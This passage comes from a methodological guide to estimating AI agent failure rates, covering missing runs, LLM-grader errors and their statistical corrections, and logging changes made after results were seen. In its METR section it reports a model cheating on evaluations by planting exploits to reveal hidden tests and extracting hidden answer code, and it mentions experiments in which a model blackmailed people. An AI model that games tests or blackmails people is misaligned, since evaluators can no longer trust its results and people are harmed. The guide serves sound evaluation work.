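Imputation fills in a missing outcome with a prediction. If the evaluator assumed that the agent would have failed in 5% of the 20 crashed runs, that would add one expected failure and leave the overall rate at 5.0%. Assuming the 10% rate seen in timed-out runs would add two expected failures and give an overall rate of 5.1%. A better prediction might use each session's length and the log of what the agent did when the user originally ran it.

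ICH describes predicting missing outcomes from similar patients, such as others who stopped treatment but whose outcomes the researchers kept recording. For the coding agent, the closest equivalent would be crashed runs with intact records. Multiple imputation fills in the missing outcomes many times with different random draws, so that the margin of error reflects the uncertainty in the predictions. If the assumption behind the predictions is wrong, the result can still be wrong despite a narrow margin of error.

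Retries and imputation can each narrow the range of possible failure rates if their assumptions are sound, retries by adding new evidence and imputation by using existing evidence. Bounds need no assumption about the missing runs, so they are the safest choice when few outcomes are missing. For the coding agent, the upper bound is less than two percentage points above the measured rate, so there is little reason to model why the machine crashed instead. An evaluator missing a quarter of the outcomes would probably need retries or imputation to say anything useful, but should still report the bounds beside the result. The section on changes after results covers the separate problem of reporting only the most favourable of several treatments.

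### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, a published result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how runs with cheating were counted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model often cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

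The test measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
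| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure is a composite strategy, and it gives a cautious estimate of ability. The model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly but cheated because it was easier. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic.

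Counting the runs as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. It also gives a horizon far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, and the upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. All of them also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, since an undetected case would count as a success under every treatment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cheating in some runs on long tasks that had appeared successful. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

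METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

A time horizon isn't a failure rate, but METR calculates it from success rates, so decisions about individual runs affect it too. METR (2026) explains the method in a note on its modelling assumptions. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

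$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon (the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half), and $\beta$ controls how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task eight times, with three honest successes, one honest failure and four cheating runs. Its success rate is 37.5% if the cheating runs count as failures, 75% if the evaluator drops them, and 87.5% if they count as successes. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.6 and no other data, these rates imply horizons of about 3.4, 50 and 205 hours, respectively. When the curve falls slowly, a moderate change in the success rate can change the horizon by a very large factor.

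METR's full calculation uses about 230 tasks, but none takes longer than 30 hours, so a few long tasks still have a large influence. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop came from a few tasks that the model had done well on.

The highest and lowest possible success rates don't always give the highest and lowest time horizons. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. An evaluator who wants the full range of possible horizons therefore has to refit the curve with different combinations of successes and failures for the missing outcomes, because counting them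 all as failures and then all as successes may miss part of the range.

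## Deciding which runs count as failures

The 54 failures recorded for the coding agent are sessions that a grader classed as failures, and the grader can be wrong. A program can compare the files before and after a session and list every change, but deciding whether the user had authorised a change often requires reading the conversation. The company therefore uses a language model as the grader. It reads the transcript and the list of changes, and flags the sessions it classes as failures.

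The grader needs a written definition, because "changed files without permission" leaves room for argument. The evaluator defines a failure as a session in which the agent creates, edits, moves or deletes at least one file outside the folder that the user had authorised by that point. Examples settle the borderline cases:

| What the agent did | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file outside the folder, then restored it | Failure | The change happened, and a crash in between would have left it in place |
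| Edited a file outside the folder, and the user approved afterwards | Failure | The agent had no permission when it acted |
| Followed a link inside the folder to a file outside it, and edited that file | Failure | The file's real location decides |
| Tried to edit a file outside the folder, but the operating system refused | Non-failure | No file changed; the evaluator counts attempts separately |
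| Ran a build script at the user's request, and the script updated a shared cache | Non-failure | The user asked for the script to run |

Another evaluator could reasonably count the cache update as a failure. If most sessions include a build, the same agent's failure rate would then be many times higher, so readers need the definition along with the rate. The examples should come from sessions outside the test sample, so that nobody writes the rules while looking at the results. If a new kind of borderline case requires changing the rules midway, the evaluator regrades the earlier runs and logs the change.

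### Blinding and double grading

The adjudication record names the grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) asks researchers who use a language model as the grader to report its exact version, prompt and configuration, any of which could affect the verdicts.

Graders should not know which system produced a run. Someone who expects a new agent to be safer may give it the benefit of the doubt in an ambiguous session. When an evaluation compares two agents, the evaluator removes their names from the transcripts and mixes the runs. This also matters when the graders are language models. Arawjo cites evidence that they favour longer answers, confident answers and their own. Removing names only partly helps, because an agent's style may still identify it. With a single agent, blinding mostly means hiding any earlier verdict on the run and the result the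 company hopes for.

Two people then grade a random sample of the runs separately, and the evaluator reports how often they disagree. The evaluator settles disagreements by a rule written beforehand, such as asking a third person who has not seen the first two verdicts. The choice of rule can matter a lot when failures are rare. If the two people disagree on four of 200 runs, counting all four as failures gives a rate two percentage points higher than counting none.

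Frequent disagreement usually means the definition needs more work. Arawjo considers a language-model grader worthwhile only if people applying the same definition would largely agree with one another. Two people can still agree and both be wrong, for instance if they overlook the same line in a long transcript.

### Correcting the rate for grading errors

A grader can miss a failure or flag a run that was fine. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-failures that it doesn't flag. If the coding agent's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, it misses one failure in five and wrongly flags one non-failure in 50.

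If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the grader flags a share $Se$ (its sensitivity) of the failures, and a share $1 - Sp$ (one minus its specificity) of everything else. The flagged rate $p$ is therefore

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta) = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + (1 - Sp).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

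$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

The numerator removes the flags that the grader would raise even if the agent never failed, which is 2% of runs here. The denominator is the difference between the rates at which the grader flags failures and non-failures. For the coding agent, the corrected rate is $(0.05 + 0.98 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 - 1) = 0.03/0.78$, or 3.85%. The expected counts behind it are:

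| | True failures | Non-failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33.2 | 20.8 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 8.3 | 1,017.7 | 1,026 |
| Total | 41.5 | 1,038.5 | 1,080 |

About 21 of the 54 flags are false, even though the grader correctly classifies 98% of non-failures. There are 25 times as many non-failures as failures, so a small error rate on non-failures produces many false flags.

The correction also applies to the ends of the confidence interval. The interval for the flagged rate, allowing for clustering, was 3.5–6.5%, and the correction changes it to 1.9–5.8%. This calculation treats the grader's two error rates as known exactly. In practice the evaluator has to estimate them, which widens the interval further.

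### Why high agreement can hide many errors

When failures are rare, a grader can miss all of them and still agree with people on most sessions, yet evaluators often justify a grader by its agreement rate. The coding agent's grader would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 97.3% of the sessions. A grader that never flagged anything would agree on 96.2%, the share of sessions that weren't failures.

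Overall agreement also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the grader had missed 21 failures and raised eight false flags, instead of the reverse, it would still have agreed with the reviewer on 97.3% of sessions, but it would have flagged about 2.7% of them rather than 5.0%.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_c$ is the agreement expected from two graders who flag at the same rates but independently of each other,

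$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}.$$

Here $A_c$ is 91.5%, because both the grader and the reviewer leave most sessions unflagged, and kappa is 0.68. On a common scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial agreement", yet the flagged rate is 30% higher than the true one, and nearly two fifths of the flags are false. Kappa would be 0 for the grader that never flags anything, so it can reveal that problem, but it can't replace the two error rates.

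Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with no real difference, using biased language-model graders. A valid test would find a difference in about 5% of such comparisons, but tests on the graders' raw pass/fail verdicts found one in about 37% when agreement (kappa) was 0.81. On rating scales, the risk of a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. The simulations deliberately included strong biases, so the 37% isn't an estimate for a typical grader, but it shows that high agreement alone doesn't rule out a false result.

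### Checking flagged and unflagged runs

A company that doubts its grader may have someone check the 54 flagged sessions by hand. A perfect reviewer would remove the 21 false flags, leaving 33 failures in 1,080 sessions, or 3.1%. This rate is too low because the grader also missed about eight failures in the sessions that nobody reviewed. Like a search for faulty cases that covers only the failures, this check can lower the failure rate but can't raise it.

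To estimate how many failures were missed, the evaluator also has to check a random sample of the unflagged sessions. Suppose a reviewer checks all 54 flagged sessions and 146 of the 1,026 unflagged ones. Each failure found in the unflagged sample stands for about seven, since 1,026 divided by 146 is 7.0. If the reviewer finds one, the estimate is 40 failures, or 3.7%. If the reviewer finds two, it is 4.4%, and if none, it is 3.1% again. The estimate isn't biased, but it depends heavily on one or two sessions.

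As in the search for faulty cases, the reviewer should see the sessions in random order and without the earlier verdicts. A reviewer who knows the grader's verdict may defer to it.

### Measuring the two error rates

In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends validating language-model graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and doing the same for language models that search transcripts for cheating or other behaviour. It also recommends using the same grader and scoring criteria for every model being compared, and keeping the grader's logs as well as those of the tested model.

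The document mostly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in some way. It also excludes tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. But a representative sample is at least as important for a claim about how often a behavior occurs. A set of obvious violations would overstate the grader's sensitivity, and a set of borderline sessions would probably understate both rates.

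The size of the sample matters too. If the evaluator hand-labels 200 of the coding agent's sessions at random, about eight will be failures. The estimated sensitivity would then rest on eight sessions, and the estimated specificity on 192. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

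$$\frac{1}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of runs that only the grader has classed, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of hand-labelled failures and non-failures. (They write the formula for correct answers instead of failures, and adjust it slightly for small samples.) For rare failures, $(1-\theta)^2$ is close to 1 and $\theta^2$ is tiny, so errors in the estimated specificity usually matter more than errors in the estimated sensitivity.

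Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a grader that marked 90% of correct answers as correct and 70% of incorrect answers as incorrect. With 1,000 test items and 200 hand-labelled ones, intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error roughly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

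They then tried it on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two answers was better, and they used a tenth of the human votes to estimate its error rates. Across 100 random splits of the data, the corrected intervals contained a model's true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. An interval that wide could be useful for a win rate near 50%, but not for deciding whether an agent fails in 2% or 8% of sessions.

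The evaluator might do better to ignore the grader and use the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for the same number of human labels, assuming that the grader could label unlimited further runs. On Chatbot Arena, human labels would have given a more precise win rate alone than they would with any of the seven graders examined. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

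The requirement is stricter when failures are rare. Their formula implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both exceed about 0.85 when half the runs are failures, and about 0.96 when 5% are.

Uncertainty about the grader's error rates can also change a decision. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a system's true failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the coding agent's rate is below 6%. A true rate of 6% would produce a flagged rate of $0.02 + 0.78 \times 0.06$, or 6.7%, and the observed flagged rate has to be far enough below 6.7% to rule out chance. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 5.2% after allowing for clustering, and the agent would pass with its observed 5.0%. If the evaluator had estimated the error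 rates from the 200 hand-labelled sessions, the threshold would fall to 4.1% and the agent would not pass.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct for the grader's errors, and it doesn't require knowing the grader's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the share of runs that the grader flagged among those people haven't labelled, then subtracts the grader's average error in the labelled sample. That error is the share of labelled runs that the grader flagged minus the share that people judged to be failures.

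Suppose the grader flags 12 of the 200 hand-labelled sessions (6.0%), and people find eight failures (4.0%). The grader's rate is two percentage points too high in this sample. It flags 42 of the other 880 sessions (4.8%), so subtracting two points gives an estimated failure rate of 2.8%.

This is lower than the 4.0% from the human labels alone because the grader flagged more sessions in the labelled sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more failures than usual. That evidence is noisy, so a tuned version of the method, known as PPI++, gives it less weight:

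$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_u - \hat{p}_l).$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the failure rate from the human labels, and $\hat{p}_u$ and $\hat{p}_l$ are the shares of unlabelled and labelled runs that the grader flagged. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the basic method, and with $\lambda = 0$ the evaluator uses only the human labels. For the coding agent's grader, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.5, which gives an estimated failure rate of 3.4%. A worse grader would get a lower $\lambda$, so the estimate would rely more on the human labels.

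Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the basic method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, if the labelled runs are a random subset of the data. The table shows roughly what 200 hand labels would achieve for the coding agent if the true rate were 3.85% and each estimate happened to match it:

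| Use of the 200 hand labels | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Random sample, hand labels alone | 1.2–6.5% |
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.5–7.2% |
| Random sample, basic prediction-powered inference | 1.2–6.5% |
| Random sample, tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.8–5.9% |
| All 54 flagged sessions and 146 random unflagged ones | 2.1–5.6% |

These intervals ignore clustering, so they can be compared with one another but not with the 1.9–5.8% given earlier. They are also rough, because each depends on a handful of failures. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the grader. Using the grader to decide which sessions to label does best, because people then examine every flagged session, and those sessions contain most of the failures.

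Arawjo advises labelling at least 30 randomly chosen items for each system or condition. That is too few when failures are rare. A sample of 30 of the coding agent's sessions would contain about one failure on average, and nearly a third of such samples would contain none. If the grader also flagged nothing in the sample, it would appear perfect. When the grader agrees with every label in a sample, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one false flag and one missed failure, and disclosing them.

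Arawjo also warns against adjusting the grader on the same labels later used to measure its errors. If the evaluator reads the disagreements and rewrites the grader's prompt to fix them, the grader will look better on those sessions than on the rest. The evaluator needs separate labelled sets for improving the grader and measuring its errors.

### When the correction breaks down

The Rogan–Gladen correction is least reliable when failures are rarer than false flags. With a specificity of 0.98, the grader flags about 2% of runs even for an agent that never fails. If the grader flagged 20 of 1,080 sessions, or 1.9%, the corrected rate would be −0.2%. Evaluators can round a negative estimate up to zero, but that doesn't show the agent never fails. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 96% of the flags would be false, and evaluators would learn more from reading the flagged runs than from the corrected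 rate.

Small errors in the specificity also change the corrected rate a lot. For the coding agent, a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.98 would lower the rate from 3.85% to 2.6%, and 0.99 would raise it to 5.1%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 would only raise the rate to 4.4%, and raising it to 0.90 would only lower the rate to 3.4%.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty came from the specificity, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV. One of them tested positive, and if that person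 had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been about 5.7%.

A grader's error rates on other data may not apply to the runs being evaluated. In *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of industrial machines, the reviewer's false-positive rate was 58% on especially hard cases, compared with an assumed 5–10% on ordinary ones. An evaluator who measured a grader's false-positive rate on borderline sessions and applied it to a random sample would subtract far too many flags as false. Error rates can also differ between tasks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, but the model might do much better at checking which files an agent changed.

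Prediction-powered inference has a different weakness. Lee and colleagues point out that it is biased if failures are more or less common in the labelled set than in the test. Suppose the evaluator measured the coding agent's grader on a set in which half the sessions were failures. The grader would flag 41% of that set, nine percentage points below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference would add those nine points to the observed 5.0% and give 14%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 3.85%, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets.

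That condition can fail when an evaluator uses one set of error rates for two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction made it appear 22 points less accurate with one grader and 33 points less accurate with another, and both intervals excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. On Gemma's answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.18 and 0.09 for the two graders, so dividing by it greatly magnified any error. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

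A grader from the same model family as the tested agent may share its blind spots. If the agent tends to treat shared settings files as part of its task, a grader built on a similar model may class those edits as authorised, making its sensitivity lower for this agent than for others. One of Fiedler's graders, Gemma 4 31B, was worse at judging answers from Gemma 3 than from Qwen, but so was Mistral Large, from another developer. The Gemma grader's raw verdicts also made Gemma 3 look worse than Qwen, the opposite of favouritism. These results don't demonstrate a family bias, but two models and a few subjects are too little evidence to rule one out.

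The evaluator can check for the problem by measuring the grader's errors on the tested agent's own runs and by trying another developer's grader on the same hand-labelled sessions. Agreement between the two graders would not rule the problem out, because both could miss the same failures.

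## Recording changes made after results were seen

The evaluator changed the definition of failure for the coding agent partway through the evaluation. At first, the grader used the path the agent typed to judge whether a file was inside the authorised folder, so an edit made through a link in that folder counted as an edit inside it. Under this rule, the grader flagged 46 of the 1,080 sessions. While reading transcripts, the evaluator noticed that some links led to files elsewhere on the machine, and changed the rule to use each file's real location. The grader then regraded every session and flagged 54, which raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 5.0%.

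The new rule is better because the company cares about which files change, not how the agent reached them. But a reader who sees only the 5.0% can't tell whether the evaluator made one change for a good reason or tried ten definitions and kept the one with the most convenient result. The reader can find this out from the change log. Its most important part is the record of which results the evaluator had seen before each change, because nobody can choose a change for its effect on results that don't exist yet.

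### What evaluators change

| What changes | How this can bias the failure rate | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Adding cases that resemble known failures raises it, and dropping such cases lowers it | Cases added and removed, and the rate with and without them |
| Prompt or tools | Adjusting them until the system fails, or stops failing, moves the rate in that direction | Each version tried, and its result |
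| Failure definition | A wider definition raises it and a narrower one lowers it | Both definitions, and the count under each |
| Number of runs | Stopping when the result looks striking or reassuring moves it towards that result | The planned and actual numbers, and the rule for stopping |
| Model version | Picking the best of several versions, or retesting a version on the cases it was fixed for, lowers it | The exact versions tested, and the cases their developers had seen |
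| Analysis | Choosing among calculations after seeing them moves it towards the preferred answer | Every calculation made, and which ones were planned |

Changing the prompt can also change what the failure rate measures. If the evaluator sees several failures and adds "stay inside the folder" to the coding agent's instructions, the new rate applies to an agent with that instruction. That rate is useful to the company only if its programmers' agent gets the same instruction.

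Adjustments can also unintentionally favour one system. Gringras built the test software for *Safety Under Scaffolding* mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study. Many small decisions, such as how to format prompts and extract answers, may have suited that model. Dropping Opus 4.6 from the analysis didn't change the study's main conclusion, but Gringras still calls for someone else to repeat the work with software built using another model.

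### Choosing the worst of many variants

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 variants of a scenario and runs each one 50 times, and the agent's true failure rate is 5% in all of them. Any differences between their results are then due to chance, yet the worst variant will typically show six failures, or 12%. A single variant has about a 10% chance of showing five or more failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is $1 - 0.896^{20}$, or 89%.

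Picking the best variant is just as misleading. Each variant has a 7.7% chance of having no failures in its 50 runs, so there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 will have none. One person could therefore report a failure rate of 12% and another 0% from the same 1,000 runs.

The usual margin of error doesn't account for this, because it's calculated as if the evaluator chose the variant before seeing the results. The exact 95% interval would lie entirely above the true rate about 1% of the time for a variant chosen in advance, but about 21% of the time for the worst of the 20 variants.

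To estimate how often the agent fails across all the variants, the evaluator can pool the 1,000 runs, which gives a rate near 5% with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. To estimate the failure rate of the worst variant, the evaluator can run it another 50 times and report only the new runs. In this example the new rate would average 5%. If the variants really differed, part of the worst variant's excess over the pooled rate would remain, and the new runs would show how much. Running each variant 500 times from the start would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the worst variant's observed rate would still typically be about 7%.

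The same selection can make a model look better than it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Some developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

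Each version's score has some random error, so the highest of several scores will on average be too high even if all the versions are equally good. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is unsurprising, since the margins of error were about 20 points either way. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may have been a real difference in quality.

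With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. This figure reflects random error alone and doesn't estimate how much Meta gained. Singh and colleagues didn't have the private versions' scores, and Meta's versions may have differed in quality. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

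Developers have good reasons to compare several versions and release the best, but publishing the winning score from that comparison introduces bias. A new round of votes on the chosen version would give an unbiased score. Singh and colleagues propose banning the withdrawal of scores, so that the results of private versions also become public, and setting a published limit on private versions, such as three at a time for each developer.

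### Revising a scenario to find a failure

Choosing the worst variant is a sound way to show that a failure can occur. One confirmed failure is enough, however many scenarios the researchers tried first. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments of June 2025, closing off the model's other options helped the researchers find out whether it would blackmail anyone at all. The 96% rate is a problem only if someone reads it as how often the model blackmails people in actual use.

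Changes made after seeing results can also be justified when an evaluator is looking for the upper limit of a model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that the evaluator in such tests may need to adjust the prompt over successive runs, for example to reduce refusals. It asks the evaluator to document each iteration, including what changed, why, and how the results changed.

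Such a log is also useful for existence claims. A failure that appeared in the second scenario tried is probably easier to provoke than one that took 500 attempts, although this also depends on the researchers' skill and which model they adjusted the scenarios against.

New runs of the chosen scenario remove only part of the bias in a claim about how often the system fails. They prevent a chance excess of failures in the original runs from inflating the failure rate for that scenario, but the evaluator still has to find out how common the scenario is in real use.

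### Stopping at a failure

Another evaluator tests a system until it fails for the first time, in run $n$, and reports a failure rate of $1/n$. This seems reasonable, since one failure in $n$ runs is what happened. But if the true failure rate is $p$, the average reported rate is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{-p \ln p}{1-p}.$$

If an evaluator stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of runs, a true failure rate of 1% produces an average reported rate of 4.7%, because early failures give very high rates. There is a 1% chance that the first run fails and the evaluator reports 100%, and an 18% chance that a failure occurs within the first 20 runs and the evaluator reports at least 5%. Late failures can't offset this, because they make the reported rate at most one percentage point too low.

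Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids the problem. An evaluator who needs a certain number of failures, for instance to study their causes, can instead choose a number $k$ of at least two beforehand, stop at the $k$th failure, and report $(k-1)/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the total number of runs. If $k$ is five and the fifth failure comes in run 401, the estimate is 4/400, or 1.0%. This estimate is unbiased if the runs are independent.

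Stopping when the results look good has the opposite effect. For example, an evaluator might test a system with a true failure rate of 5% and check the results after 100 runs. If there are fewer than five failures, the evaluator stops and reports the rate. Otherwise, the evaluator does another 100 runs and reports the rate for all 200. The reported rate averages 4.6%. If the evaluator instead dismisses a first 100 with five or more failures as a trial and reports only the second 100, the average falls to 4.1%.

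Both evaluators could accurately describe every run they reported and still mislead readers. The log therefore needs to include the planned number of runs, the reason for stopping, and any batch the evaluator set aside.

### Retesting after a fix

When a developer changes a system because of its failures, rerunning the cases in which it failed shows whether the system now handles them. But the new results can't simply replace the old ones in the failure rate.

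Suppose the coding agent's failures were random, with a 5% risk in every session. Rerunning only the 54 failed sessions with the same agent would produce about three failures. If the evaluator replaced the original 54 results with these, the failure rate would fall from 5% to about 0.25% even though the agent had not improved. Rerunning all 1,080 sessions would avoid this mistake.

If the developer has studied the failures, even rerunning every sampled session won't show whether a fix works more widely. It may work for the particular links or folder names in those sessions and do little elsewhere. The evaluator needs to test it on fresh cases, which at the invented company can come from the 38,800 of the month's 40,000 sessions that were never sampled. The evaluator can still use the old sessions to check that known failures don't return.

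Sometimes the model changes without the evaluator's knowledge. Gringras found that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered 2,000 requests recorded under Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras excluded those answers and reports no results for Gemini 3 Pro on the affected benchmark. Evaluators should save both the model name they requested and the name returned with each response, because a provider may route requests to a different version.

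### Correcting a faulty test

Evaluators sometimes discover an error in the test after seeing the results. They should correct it, because otherwise they would publish a rate they know to be false. Gringras noticed a false gap of 48 percentage points between results on a set of factual questions, caused by a bug in the program that read the models' answers. Comparing the raw responses with their scores revealed the bug.

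People tend to look for bugs when a result surprises them, so a bug that produces the expected result can easily go unnoticed, just as a faulty case does when a reviewer checks only the failures. The evaluator should therefore apply a correction to every run, whether it raises or lowers the failure rate, and report the results from before and after the correction.

In 2026, Epoch AI made a large correction to FrontierMath, the set of difficult mathematics problems it maintains. On 11 May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

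Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update, released on 12 June, that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The page gives the numbers separately for Tier 4, the hardest group, and for the rest. It also links to the old version, so the earlier results are still available.

Such a correction can change a score even if the model stays the same. Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4, leaving 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 but none of those seven, the removals alone would raise its score from 40% to 47%. Corrections to another 12 Tier 4 problems could move its score in either direction.

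Correcting a benchmark can make trends in scores harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the new version, says that the corrected version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". A newer model may score higher on the corrected set than an older model did on the original because the newer model is better, the problems are now correct, or both. To separate these effects, a reader would have to compare one model across both versions, or both models on the same version.

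Small changes are worth recording too. The log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page has dated entries with version numbers, even for upgrades to the software that runs the tests. In November 2025, Epoch AI began accepting runs in which up to 2% of the samples failed, which is one problem on a 50-problem test. It said that 2% was usually well within the standard error.

A later entry is about a public example problem with an error in its wording. Several models had answered the problem correctly as written but were marked wrong. Epoch AI fixed the wording but left those scores unchanged, because it publishes the example problems only as an illustration. It recorded this reason in the log, where readers who notice the discrepancy can find it.

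### Keeping tuning cases out of the final test

Many changes are harmless if the evaluator makes them on cases that don't count towards the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the cases into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five cases, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the cases, for adjusting prompts and settings;
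- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final result only.

Nobody should look at the evaluation set during tuning. The network says that reporting results on the cases used for tuning is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It offers the percentages as a starting point and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more.

Those shares suit tests of what a model can do, where finding good prompts and settings may take many attempts. For a frequency claim, most of the cases should go into the final set. If the coding agent's evaluator kept only a quarter of the 1,200 sessions for the final test, a 5% failure rate would have a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points either way instead of 1.2, before allowing for clustering. The evaluator also has less to tune, because the agent's prompt and tools should already match those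 the programmers use. Practice sessions are needed mainly to check the grader and the rebuilt environments.

The sets should also have no users in common. Two sessions from one user may involve the same files and the same unusual links, so a grader that the evaluator has adjusted on one will probably do better on the other. Sessions from users outside the 240 in the sample avoid this.

The final set is no longer unbiased once the evaluator acts on its results. For example, an evaluator who changes the prompt in response to the results and reruns the same cases is using the final set as a tuning set. The evaluator should then draw fresh cases or, if none exist, as with a fixed public benchmark, report both the first result and the later one.

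Every log should also have a label showing whether the run was for debugging, tuning or the final result, as the network recommends. Otherwise, someone could later relabel a bad final run as a practice run. The network suggests three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0, with the first number for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments and the third for bug fixes. The version number doesn't show how much the results changed. A bug fix like the one in the answer-reading program could move a rate by 48 points, so the log should also record the size of the effect.

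### Preregistration

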